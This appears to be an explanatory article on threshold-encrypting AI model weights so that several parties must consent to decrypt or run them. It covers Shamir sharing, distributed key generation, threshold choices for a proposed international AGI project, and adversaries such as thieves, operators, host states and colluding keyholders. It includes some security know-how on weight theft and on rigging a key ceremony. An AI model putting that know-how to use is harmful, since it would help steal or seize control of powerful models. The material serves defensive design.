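# Threshold-encrypted model weights that need several parties to decrypt and run

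## What model weights are and how a secret can be shared

Threshold-encrypted model weights are AI model weights encrypted so that several parties must act together before anyone can read or run them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the program that uses them they make up the trained model. A threshold rule, written t-of-n, sets how many parties are needed. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three of the five keyholders must take part, and any three will do. The keyholders might be the developer, a government body and some outside auditors, or several companies that don't trust one another.

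Threshold-encrypted model weights combine two well-understood techniques, encryption and splitting a secret into shares. The hard part is that a model is useful only while it runs, and ordinary encryption does not protect the weights during that time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists "shared model governance" as an open problem, alongside preventing model theft.

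### What a finished model does when it runs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies the list it receives by a large table of weights (a matrix), applies a simple function to each result and passes the new list to the next layer. After dozens of layers, the model has a score for every token that could come next. Running a finished model on an input is called inference.

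Here is one step in miniature. Take the input (2, 1) and a matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (1, −3). The first row gives 3×2 − 1×1 = 5, the second gives 1×2 − 3×1 = −1. A common choice for the simple function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so the layer's output is (5, 0). That function is nonlinear, and the model needs it: multiplying by two matrices in a row amounts to multiplying by one other matrix, so without something nonlinear in between, a hundred layers could do no more than one. (Real models also multiply some of the intermediate lists with each other, but the weights come in as shown.)

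The program that uses the weights is short, but the weights are very large. In a study of how to prevent weight theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) puts the storage for frontier models in the terabytes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights.

### Why the weights are the thing to control

Once training is over, nearly everything that went into it is in that one file. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which someone who steals the weights avoids. By RAND's account, a thief then needs two more things. One is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from the file itself. The other is enough computing power for inference, which RAND estimates at less than $0.005 per thousand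 tokens. (RAND's conversion to "roughly $0.0065 per word" must mean per thousand words.) At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy some 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for models long since overtaken, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, running a stolen model would still cost far less than training one. They leave out the upfront cost of hardware, since a terabyte of weights is too large for a laptop's memory and has to be held in the fast memory of many processors at once.

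Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Two terabytes can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

RAND treats the size of the weights file as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. By contrast, an engineer can memorise the architecture, and much of the training data came from the public internet. RAND also observes that most uses of a model don't require free read access to the weights. Customers and most employees need only the model's answers. Joint control depends on this, because a shared key could not protect the weights if everyone who used the model needed a copy of the file.

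None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, and RAND excludes such models. It also doesn't help after a leak. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Encryption moves the problem to the key

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, and a key turns it back. In symmetric encryption the same key does both. The standard choice is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which works on blocks of 128 bits with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. Public-key methods are much slower, which is why, according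 to NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, people don't use them on large amounts of data. Instead, they encrypt the big file with AES and encrypt the AES key with the public key.

Encrypting a two-terabyte model shrinks the secret that needs guarding to 32 bytes, but anyone who has those 32 bytes and the encrypted file has the model. If the key is encrypted under a second key, someone must then hold the second key. Shamir (1979) remarks in *How to Share a Secret* that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". He also points out that a single well-guarded copy of the key can be lost in one accident, while keeping several copies protects against accidents but gives thieves and traitors more chances to take it.

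### Additive sharing

Cutting the key into pieces is a bad way to share it. If four people each hold a quarter of a 256-bit key, any three of them are missing only 64 bits, and a well-equipped attacker can try every possible value of those bits. Secret sharing avoids this problem because a group with too few shares learns nothing about the key, however much computing power it has.

The simplest version uses addition on a clock with 17 positions, 0 to 16, where 0 follows 16. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 17. Suppose the secret is 7. To share it among three parties, we pick two numbers at random, say 12 and 9, and choose the third so that all three add up to 7. The third must be 3, because 12 + 9 + 3 = 24, and 24 is 7 on this clock. Each party gets one number.

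Suppose the first two parties combine their numbers, 12 and 9, which add to 4 modulo 17. The secret is 4 plus the third party's number, again modulo 17. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16, so the secret is too, and the two parties have learned nothing about it.

Additive shares also allow some arithmetic. Suppose the parties hold a second secret, 5, as the shares 1, 6 and 15. If each party adds its two shares, they get 13, 15 and 1, which sum to 29, or 12 on the clock, which is 7 + 5. The parties have added two hidden numbers without anyone seeing either. Multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work and some messages between the parties, which adds overhead to running a model on shares because inference consists mostly of multiplications.

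The additive scheme needs every share, so if one party loses its number or refuses to cooperate, the others cannot recover the secret.

### Shamir's scheme

To let any t of n parties recover the secret, Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet and no five can. With ordinary padlocks this takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. (Every possible group of five needs a lock that none of them can open and everyone else can, and there are 462 such groups.)

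Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. To share a secret, a dealer makes it the polynomial's value at x = 0, chooses the other coefficients at random, and gives each party a different point elsewhere on the curve.

In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two parties can recover the secret, so the curve is a line. Suppose the secret is again 7, the randomly chosen slope is 4, and arithmetic is modulo 17. The line is then 7 + 4x. Party 1 gets its value at x = 1, which is 11, party 2 gets its value at x = 2, which is 15, and party 3 gets its value at x = 3, which is 19, or 2 modulo 17.

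Parties 1 and 2 can recover the secret with ordinary arithmetic. The line rises by 15 − 11 = 4 from x = 1 to x = 2, so the secret, its value at x = 0, is 11 − 4 = 7. Parties 1 and 3 need clock arithmetic. The line goes from 11 to 2 over two steps, a change of −9, which is 8 on the clock. It therefore rises by 4 per step, and the secret is again 11 − 4 = 7.

Now take party 1 alone, holding 11. For every secret it might guess, exactly one slope fits:

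| Guessed secret | Slope that fits a share of 11 | What party 2 would then hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 |

The other thirteen guesses work out the same way. Since the dealer (whoever makes the shares) picked the slope uniformly at random, no row is more likely than another, and party 1 knows no more about the secret than it did before it got its share. This secrecy depends on the clock arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and a slope of zero or more, party 1 could conclude from a share of 11 that the secret is at most 11.

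For the general case Shamir takes a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of parties, and does everything modulo p. Any t parties with points $(x_i, y_i)$ recover the secret s by the standard interpolation formula:

$$s = \sum_i y_i \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{x_j}{x_j - x_i} \pmod p$$

For parties 1 and 3, the two multipliers are 10 and 8 (division modulo 17 means finding the number that multiplies back correctly), and 10×11 + 8×2 = 126, which is 7 modulo 17. Each term in the sum involves only one party's share, so a keyholder can do its part of a calculation privately and hand over only the result. Threshold decryption relies on this to let keyholders decrypt together without rebuilding the key anywhere.

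Shamir lists some practical advantages. A share is no bigger than the secret, so a share of a 256-bit key is about 32 bytes. The dealer can issue a new share without changing the others. It can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With slope 10 in place of 4, the shares become 0, 10 and 3. A thief who stole party 2's old share, 15, and later steals party 3's new one, 3, will compute the wrong secret, 5.

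This scheme has two weaknesses that matter for model weights. The first is that the dealer knows the secret, and a developer that trained the model on its own machines has also had the plaintext weights (the weights in readable form). Sharing a key afterwards can't undo that, so the other parties have to trust that the developer deleted its copies. The second appears in Shamir's own example, a device that signs a company's cheques when any three executives insert their cards. The device builds a temporary copy of the signing key and destroys it afterwards. While that copy exists, the whole secret is in one place, and its security depends entirely on the device.

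One can split either the decryption key or the weights themselves, number by number, into shares. The arithmetic is the same, but a share of the key fits on a slip of paper, while one party's shares of all the weights are together at least about as large as the model.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights on a disk are at rest, weights moving over a network are in transit, and weights that a processor is multiplying are in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, writes in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that protection at rest and in transit is now common and protection in use is "the new frontier".

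A machine can't do useful arithmetic on weights encrypted with AES. A weight of 3 multiplied by an input of 2 should give 6, but AES makes the weight part of a scrambled block, and doubling that block and decrypting it gives a meaningless result. So the machine has to decrypt the weights into memory before it can multiply anything, and from then on anyone with enough control over the machine can copy them. Physical access can be enough. RAND describes attacks in which someone freezes a computer's memory chips with liquid nitrogen, restarts the machine and reads what is left in them, including encryption keys.

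RAND grades security in five levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Level 1, meant for amateur attackers, includes best-effort encryption of the stored weights. Level 2 adds encryption in transit and proper key management. Protection in use by special hardware appears only at level 4, which is meant for leading state-sponsored groups, and RAND qualifies it with "when available".

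A joint key on the stored file therefore protects a model well as long as nobody runs it. This is useful for a backup or a model its developer has shelved. But a commercial model's weights are in use almost all the time, because customers expect answers at any hour. Once five keyholders have agreed to the decryption, the operator of the machine has the plaintext weights and can run them without asking again.

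### Four ways to run a jointly controlled model

There are four main ways to close this gap. The first uses an enclave, an area of a processor that the hardware shields from the machine's owner. The keyholders can jointly release the key to the enclave once they have checked a signed report of the program inside (attestation). The weights are in plaintext only within the enclave, so the guarantee depends on the chip and its maker, and the Confidential Computing Consortium does not include long, invasive physical attacks on the chip among those such hardware is meant to stop. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), each party holds a share of every weight, and the parties run the model by calculating on their shares and exchanging messages. Nobody sees a weight unless enough parties pool their shares, but the messages create a lot of network traffic. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows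 arithmetic on encrypted data, so one machine can run the model on encrypted weights and the keyholders jointly decrypt only the answer. It is slow, and as the Consortium points out, the encryption alone does not guarantee that the machine performed the right operations. Model splitting gives each party a different part of the network in plaintext, so every input has to pass through all of them. It adds little computation, but it has no security proof and relies on how hard it would be for one party to retrain the parts it lacks.

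## Deciding what needs joint consent and setting the threshold

However a jointly controlled model runs, somebody must first decide who the parties are, how many of them must agree, and what they are agreeing to. Reuel and colleagues use the term "shared model governance" for dividing control over a model among several parties, so that training or inference requires "the agreement of all parties". They credit the idea to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), but *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already used the term for a model split into pieces held by different parties.

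Taken literally, "all parties" is an n-of-n rule, which a lower threshold loosens.

Bluemke and colleagues compare joint control to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. They propose it as an answer to what they call the copy problem, in which anyone who receives a piece of information controls what happens to it next. Their reasons for joint control are mostly commercial or regulatory. Companies that pooled data, computers or staff to build a model may want a guarantee of how they will divide the profits. A public body and a firm may want different things from the same model. A firm might also give an outsider a share of control to show that it is following a rule, since the outsider would then know how and when the model is in use.

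There is a more alarming reason, which is that a few people could gain sole use of very capable AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with it. A coup has so far needed many people's cooperation, and any of them could refuse. Someone with exclusive access to AI that beats top experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking would need far fewer helpers. Such a person wouldn't have to steal anything, because a chief executive or an official could demand exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity. (The argument assumes AI much more capable than what existed in 2025.)

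The report recommends both security that holds even against senior executives and sharing AI capabilities among several independent stakeholders. Sharing capabilities differs from sharing a key. If five organisations can each run the model, none has exclusive use of it, but any of them can misuse it alone. With a joint key, no organisation can run the model alone, and one that is outvoted cannot use it at all.

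### Nine states and a two-thirds key

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), in enough detail to calculate with. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation that began in the 1960s. Its nine founding states would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Half of the project's computing would be in the US.

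MacAskill proposes that, "if technically feasible", an international AGI project would encrypt its model's weights and give each founding state a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. A footnote in a reposted copy of the proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar. MacAskill wants the rule to guard against defection by the US, for example if a US government took full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

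MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and he adds in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about the whole project since first writing it. The note is still useful here because its specifics show where a key rule and a voting rule can differ.

Votes in the project go by equity. The US would have 52%, so it could settle ordinary decisions alone and block any that need two thirds of the votes. Each of the nine states holds an equal share of the key, and two thirds of them, or six, can decrypt the weights. The other eight states could therefore decrypt the weights without the US, although they could never outvote it. A guard against US defection should presumably allow this, but it also means that six of them could use the key in breach of the project's own voting rules. If the project instead issued 100 shares of the key in proportion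 to equity, with a threshold of 67, the US could block every decryption, since the other states together would hold only 48.

For major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, MacAskill asks for two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement may matter more than the votes. Companies can buy into the 23% of equity open to later investors, but they get no voting rights. If companies bought all of it and the votes attached to it lapsed, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two thirds. The plain-English draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note includes the vote-share rule but omits the founder requirement and has no clause on the key. A negotiator who started from that draft would have to restore both, because they constrain the US most.

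### How many can run it, block it or lose it

Under a t-of-n rule, any t parties can run the model, any n − t + 1 can block it, and the group can lose up to n − t shares and still decrypt the weights. For a 6-of-9 rule, those numbers are six, four and three. After three losses, all six remaining keyholders must agree to run the model, so each has a veto until the group issues new shares. If a fourth share is lost before then, the encrypted file can no longer be decrypted.

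The four chip-supply states together are just enough to block the model from running. The Five Eyes can also block it on their own, but they are one state short of being able to run it. The US needs five partners to run the model and three to block it. Of the 84 groups of six that could run it, 28 don't include the US.

A higher threshold makes the weights harder to steal, but it also means that fewer absences or refusals are enough to stop the model from running. The table below assumes that a thief has a 5% chance of getting any given holder's share. The last column assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed. All these chances are assumed to be independent.

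| Rule | Can run | Can block | Shares it can lose | Chance a thief gets enough shares | Chance too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 120 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 512 billion | 1 in 2.7 |

The theft figure for 6-of-9 comes from adding up the chances that the thief gets exactly six, seven, eight or nine shares:

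$$\sum_{k=6}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{9-k} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{-6}$$

Nearly all of the chance of theft comes from the first term, 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, which is 1.13 in a million. The 5% is illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 10% per holder, the chance of theft rises to about 1 in 16,000, and at 20% to about 1 in 330. Against a leading intelligence service, 20% may not be pessimistic.

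The last column matters mainly for a model in service rather than one in storage. If a service needed the holders' approval at every moment, a 1-in-1,600 chance that too few were available would take it offline for about five and a half hours a year. An n-of-n rule, the literal reading of the definition, would keep it offline more than a third of the time.

Deliberate refusal is harder to quantify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that discusses "shareable execution control", warns that stakeholders might shut down their parts of a system so often that it is no longer worth sharing. MacAskill's project would also face this problem with its data centres' kill switches, which the leaders of all the founding states could access. If any one leader can use a switch alone, a single state can stop the computing, whatever the key's threshold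 is. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept this and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

People disagree about whether stopping a model should be easy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on governing AI through hardware, argues that remote throttling and licence withdrawal should require several parties' authorisation, because a single party could use them against commercial competitors or for political ends. It also cites Lennart Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else can switch off. The right choice seems to depend on which mistake is worse. If the worst outcome is a dangerous model that nobody can stop, a small blocking group is good. If it is one government coercing the others by threatening to cut off their hospitals and companies,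 the blocking group should be larger, and 6-of-9, which needs four states to block, is a reasonable compromise.

### When holders fail together

The figure of 1 in 870,000 depends on the nine holders failing independently. Suppose instead that all nine keep their shares in the same software, and that a thief has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that exposes every share at once. The chance of losing the model is then at least 1%, more than 8,000 times higher, whether the threshold is five or nine.

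An alliance has a similar effect. MacAskill picked the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and those arrangements could let one break-in reach all of them. Suppose a single break-in, again with a 5% chance, exposes all five of their shares, while each of the other four states independently has a 5% chance of losing its share. The thief then needs one more share, and the chance of getting at least one from those four is 18.5%. The overall chance of getting enough shares is 5% times 18.5%, which is 0.93% or about 1 in 108, even though each state is still only 5% likely to lose its share.

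Giving each holder different software, suppliers and sites would help with the first problem. For the second, the project could set a separate threshold for each group of states. It could split the key additively into two parts, sharing one among the Five Eyes as 4-of-5 and the other among the remaining states as 2-of-4. Decryption would still take at least six states, but a thief inside the Five Eyes network would need two more shares instead of one, and the chance of getting them would drop to about 1 in 1,400. However, any two Five Eyes states could now block decryption, and the other states could decrypt without the US only if all four of its Five Eyes partners took part.

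### What the keyholders are approving

MacAskill's key rule covers one act, decrypting the weights. A designer could ask for joint consent to other acts too, more or less often.

| Act that needs consent | What keyholders control | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| One release | Whether the weights ever leave a locked environment | Everything done with them afterwards, and all use inside that environment |
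| Each start of a server | Whether a given machine begins to run the model | What users ask the model to do until someone switches the machine off |
| Each time-limited session | The same, with an end date | What users ask it during the session |
| Each query | Whether the model answers a particular request | What people do with the answers, and harmful tasks cut into harmless-looking requests |

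*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", which resembles consent to one release. AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model on those chips, but the weights won't work outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. The paper concedes that locking does not prevent misuse inside the developer's own environment, and treats it as "a tool to delay or gate deployment". That is a serious gap if the concern is insiders using the model on their own, because a chief executive with access to the authorised machines could do so for months without asking for the key.

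*ARCHES* gives a very simple example of joint consent, a program that won't start until several users have typed their passwords. A server can run for months after it starts, and the keyholders who approved the start don't see what anyone asks the model to do in that time. Bluemke and colleagues expected a party with a share of control to know how and when the model is in use, but a party with a share in a start-up key knows only when it is in use.

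Sessions limit how long a mistake lasts. If each approval expires after 24 hours, four states that change their minds will stop the model within a day by not renewing. But at least six governments must then each give 365 approvals a year, so in practice an official on duty or a piece of software will approve most of them.

If every query needs joint consent, the approvals have to be automatic. A service with a million queries a day receives about twelve a second, and each would need six approvals. The keyholders would therefore write a rule in advance, have their computers apply it, and review the exceptions. They would then be consenting to the rule, and anyone able to change the software could change what they have consented to. They would also have to read users' queries, or trust a program to read them, which customers may not accept.

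Requiring separate consent for each start, session or query only works if the machine hides the decrypted weights from its operator. Otherwise, the parties who consent to the first start are in effect consenting to all later use, because the operator can keep a copy of the weights.

A group can use several thresholds at once. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so it could need all nine founders, while a one-day session could need six or even five. Under MacAskill's voting rules, major decisions include when to deploy a model and what limits to set in its specification (the document that sets out how it should behave). Day-to-day use within those limits isn't on the list, so it would presumably need only a simple majority, which the US has. The other founders could therefore join a unanimous vote to start a model and then have no say in its day-to-day use.

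### Adversaries to name in advance

A threshold that is strong against one adversary can be worthless against another, so a designer should list the adversaries before choosing the threshold.

A joint key helps most against an outside thief, who must break into six places to get it. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), keeping weights from top-tier attackers is one of the hardest problems in AI security, and a successful thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The thief can also avoid needing the key by copying the weights while they are in use. Reuel and colleagues mention that an attacker can also send a model many queries and try to replicate it from the answers, which requires no key shares.

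The operator, the organisation whose staff run the machines, is better placed than any thief to copy the weights. MacAskill's project would contract its development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Unless the chips encrypt the weights during training, the keyholders have to trust each contractor not to keep a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights at a small number of physical sites, with security that protects against insiders and that another party can verify.

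*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that a company may be unable to keep out a determined nation state without government assistance. A host government that helps guard the weights against foreign states is also best placed to seize them, because it can enter the building and give orders to the operator.

A host state can also block a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The stated concern was a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic described as a narrow issue. The Review calls the order the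 first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin returning on 1 July.

Eight of MacAskill's nine keyholders are foreign to the US, and a joint key would not have protected them from an order like this one. They could decrypt the weights, but they couldn't make a data centre in the US run the model. They would have to use the half of the computing that lies outside the US, and have either a complete copy of the encrypted weights there or enough shares of the weights themselves. So a threshold determines who can run a model only if those parties also have the file and the machines.

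The choice of t protects most directly against colluding keyholders, who are also the adversary that leaves the least evidence. Because shares are just numbers, six holders can send them to each other, compute the key and tell the other three nothing, and the key works just as it would after a proper decision. *ARCHES* recommends giving shared control only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and being able to revoke it when someone suspects abuse, but revocation comes too late if the suspects have already pooled their shares. The threshold should therefore be high enough that any t holders include at least one who would refuse and tell the rest. For the nine founders, that depends on whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would each refuse if the five allies pressed them to join.

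If the plan relies on enclaves, the keyholders also have to trust the hardware maker. A maker that controls the chip's signing keys could forge the report that the keyholders check, and all nine would then send their shares to the wrong program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says that no single government, vendor or regulatory body should hold sole authority over hardware enforcement. It asks for an open interface for checking the chips, even if the engineering behind it stays secret. In MacAskill's project, the maker and the host state could act as one adversary. Nvidia, the chip designer in his account of the supply chain, is an American company, and a US government that wanted the weights could pressure both the data centres and the firm that vouches for their chips.

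## Encrypting the stored weights and sharing the key

Suppose the nine founding states have settled on a 6-of-9 rule. They need to create a key that nobody ever holds whole, encrypt the weights file with it, and have six working shares whenever they want to decrypt the file, perhaps ten years from now. The mathematics for this is old and mostly settled. Looking after the shares and finding every copy of the weights made before encryption are harder.

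### Generating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the dealer, who in Shamir's scheme could keep a copy of the secret. Each keyholder picks a random secret and deals shares of it to all the keyholders. The joint secret is the sum of these secrets, and nobody ever computes it.

This example again uses a 2-of-3 rule, with arithmetic modulo 17. Each party picks a random line and privately sends every other party the line's value at the recipient's number. Each party then adds the values it received to its own line's value at its own number.

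| Line | Value for party 1 | Value for party 2 | Value for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 picks 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Party 2 picks 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Party 3 picks 11 + 14x | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum, which is the party's share | 11 | 15 | 2 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 4x, so these are the shares a dealer would have handed out for the secret 7. This time nobody has seen the 7. Party 1 knows it contributed 4 to the sum, but it can't tell what the others contributed.

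The parties also need a public key so that others can encrypt things for them. In this example they use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps and so match the clock. Party 1 publishes 8⁴ = 79, party 2 publishes 8⁹ = 76, and party 3 publishes 8¹¹ = 23. Multiplying powers adds the exponents, and 4 + 9 + 11 = 24, which is 7 on the clock, so the product of the three is 8⁷ = 72. This is the joint public key. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by trial. Real systems use about 2²⁵⁶ possible exponents, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent from the public key.

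The published powers also let the parties catch a bad share. Party 1 publishes 8² = 64 for its slope as well. Party 3 received a 10 from party 1, so it computes 8¹⁰ = 93 and compares it with 79 × 64³, which is also 93. A wrong share wouldn't match, and party 3 would complain before anyone used the key.

According to *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023), Pedersen proposed the first practical scheme of this kind. Gennaro and colleagues later found that dishonest parties could skew the resulting key by waiting to see what the others had sent, then lodging complaints to get chosen parties disqualified.

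A worse attack applies directly to a 6-of-9 rule. Suppose parties 1 and 2 have published 79 and 76, whose product is 30 modulo 103, and party 3 has waited. Party 3 picks 2 as the group's private key, which makes the public key 64, and publishes 9, because 30 × 9 is 64 modulo 103. If this works, party 3 alone knows the whole private key. The share checks normally prevent this, because a party that doesn't know its own secret can't send matching shares to t honest parties. But it can send them if fewer than t parties are honest. In *REACTIVE*, a paper on how elections handle decryption keys, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out that Pedersen designed his protocol for cases where n is at least 2t − 1. A threshold of six would need at least eleven holders, and there are nine. By their argument, four colluding founders, two short of the threshold, could finish the ceremony knowing the entire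 key, because the other five are too few to catch them.

No one could detect this afterwards from the published record, which is the same as after an honest run. Preventing it takes little extra work. Either every party commits to its numbers before anyone reveals theirs, or every party proves that it knows the exponents behind its numbers, as the voting software ElectionGuard requires. Leaving out both safeguards is an easy mistake to make, and Benaloh and colleagues found it in a published protocol that came with a security proof.

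They are more worried about the keyholders. In real elections, keyholders rarely have the expertise to check what their devices do. They usually run identical software from a single supplier and press the buttons they are told to press. Nine governments could do better if each brought its own hardware and implementation of an agreed protocol, but they would have to decide to pay for it.

### Locking the weights

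The machine with the finished model generates a random 256-bit key, the weight key, and encrypts the weights with AES. The usual mode, GCM, adds a short tag to the ciphertext that makes decryption fail visibly if anyone has changed even one bit. The machine then encrypts ("wraps") the weight key under the joint public key. Wrapping uses only the public key, so a developer can encrypt each new version of a model without gathering the nine governments that act as keyholders.

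ElGamal encryption is a common way to wrap the weight key. The machine picks a random number, say 3, and stores 8³ mod 103 = 100 next to the file. It also raises the public key, 72, to the same power, which gives 72³ mod 103 = 79, and uses 79 as a mask to scramble the weight key. Afterwards it should erase the 3, the mask, the weight key and the plaintext weights.

Distributed key generation does not enforce that erasure. Whoever runs the machine has both the weights and the weight key, and could keep the key, wrap it under their own public key instead of the keyholders', or encrypt the wrong file. Six keyholders can detect the last two by opening the encrypted file and comparing its contents with the model, but this test cannot detect a secretly kept copy of the weight key. The keyholders should run the test before the developer deletes the originals, because deleting them after a faulty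 encryption would destroy the model.

Most of the file handling already exists as software. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a format in which many developers publish models. It encrypts each tensor (a table of weights) under its own key and encrypts those keys under one master key. The file's header, which lists the tensors' names and shapes, stays readable, so existing programs can still find and load one tensor at a time. A digital signature exposes tampering with the header. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 707 tensors, encryption adds 178 kilobytes to a file of about 65 gigabytes.

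The cost falls on loading. With Hugging Face's Transformers software, loading Qwen3-32B took 21 seconds in plaintext and 108 seconds encrypted. With vLLM, which is built for serving many users, it took 7.6 seconds and 112 seconds. Once loaded, the model ran at the same speed, because the decrypted tensors simply stay in memory as plaintext. Very little of the delay is cryptography. Of the 0.41 seconds it took to load one 300-megabyte tensor, decryption accounted for 0.055, and the rest went on copying data around. At the measured rate, one machine would need just under an hour to load a two-terabyte model. At the speed of the decryption step alone, it would need about six minutes. (The plaintext times also look flattering. The test server kept its models on an ordinary hard disk, which can't deliver 65 gigabytes in 7.6 seconds, so those runs were presumably reading a copy already in memory.)

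CryptoTensors doesn't use threshold decryption. A key broker, a service that Zhu and colleagues assume is trustworthy, sends the master key to any machine that meets the conditions in the header. A group of keyholders could replace the broker by wrapping the master key under their joint public key, though Zhu and colleagues don't try this. Intel's OpenVINO, Microsoft's Windows ML and CoreWeave's Tensorizer also support encrypted models. Zhu and colleagues criticize the first two for depending on their own formats and runtimes, and Tensorizer for its custom format and limited key management.

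Zhu and colleagues write that a developer can safely distribute the encrypted weights even through public model hubs. That seems unwise for a jointly controlled model, because a thief would then need only six key shares to decrypt the file, and nobody could ever withdraw it. If one country held the only copy, it could refuse to hand it over. Giving each founder a copy of the encrypted file is probably a sensible compromise.

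### Three ways to open the file

The crudest way to decrypt the weights is for six holders to bring their shares to one machine and compute the private key there. That machine can then decrypt every file encrypted under the joint key, including models encrypted later.

Threshold decryption avoids this. In the small example, the wrapped file comes with the number 100, and unlocking it requires 100 raised to the power 7. Parties 1 and 3 hold shares 11 and 2. Party 1 computes 100¹¹ = 13 on its own machine, and party 3 computes 100² = 9. Anyone can then raise each result to that party's multiplier, 10 for party 1 and 8 for party 3, and multiply them to get the mask, 13¹⁰ × 9⁸ = 79. The machine uses the mask to unwrap the weight key, and the 7 has never existed anywhere. If a party sends a wrong number, the GCM tag won't match, and if each number comes with a proof of correctness, the others can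 tell who sent the wrong one.

The third way does without a key and shares the weights themselves, number by number.

| Method | What each holder stores | What comes together on one machine | What its operator can open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassembling the key | About 32 bytes | The joint private key, then the weights | Every file locked under the joint key |
| Threshold decryption | About 32 bytes | One file's weight key, then the weights | That file |
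| Sharing the whole weights file | At least about as much as the model's own size | The weights, unless the parties compute on the shares | That model |

The first two methods end with plaintext weights on some machine, and its operator can copy them. Threshold decryption limits the damage to one model, so there is little reason to choose reassembly. Sharing the whole file can avoid the plaintext, but only if the parties also run the model on their shares. It is an inefficient way to store weights. Nine shares of a two-terabyte model take up at least 18 terabytes, and to issue fresh shares, each holder sends two terabytes to each of the other eight, or 144 terabytes in all. The same exchange for a 32-byte key takes about two kilobytes.

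### What custody takes: the DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names like example.org into network addresses. Since 2010 its operators have signed the records at its top level, the root, and trust in those signatures depends on one key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages this key under contract to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules.

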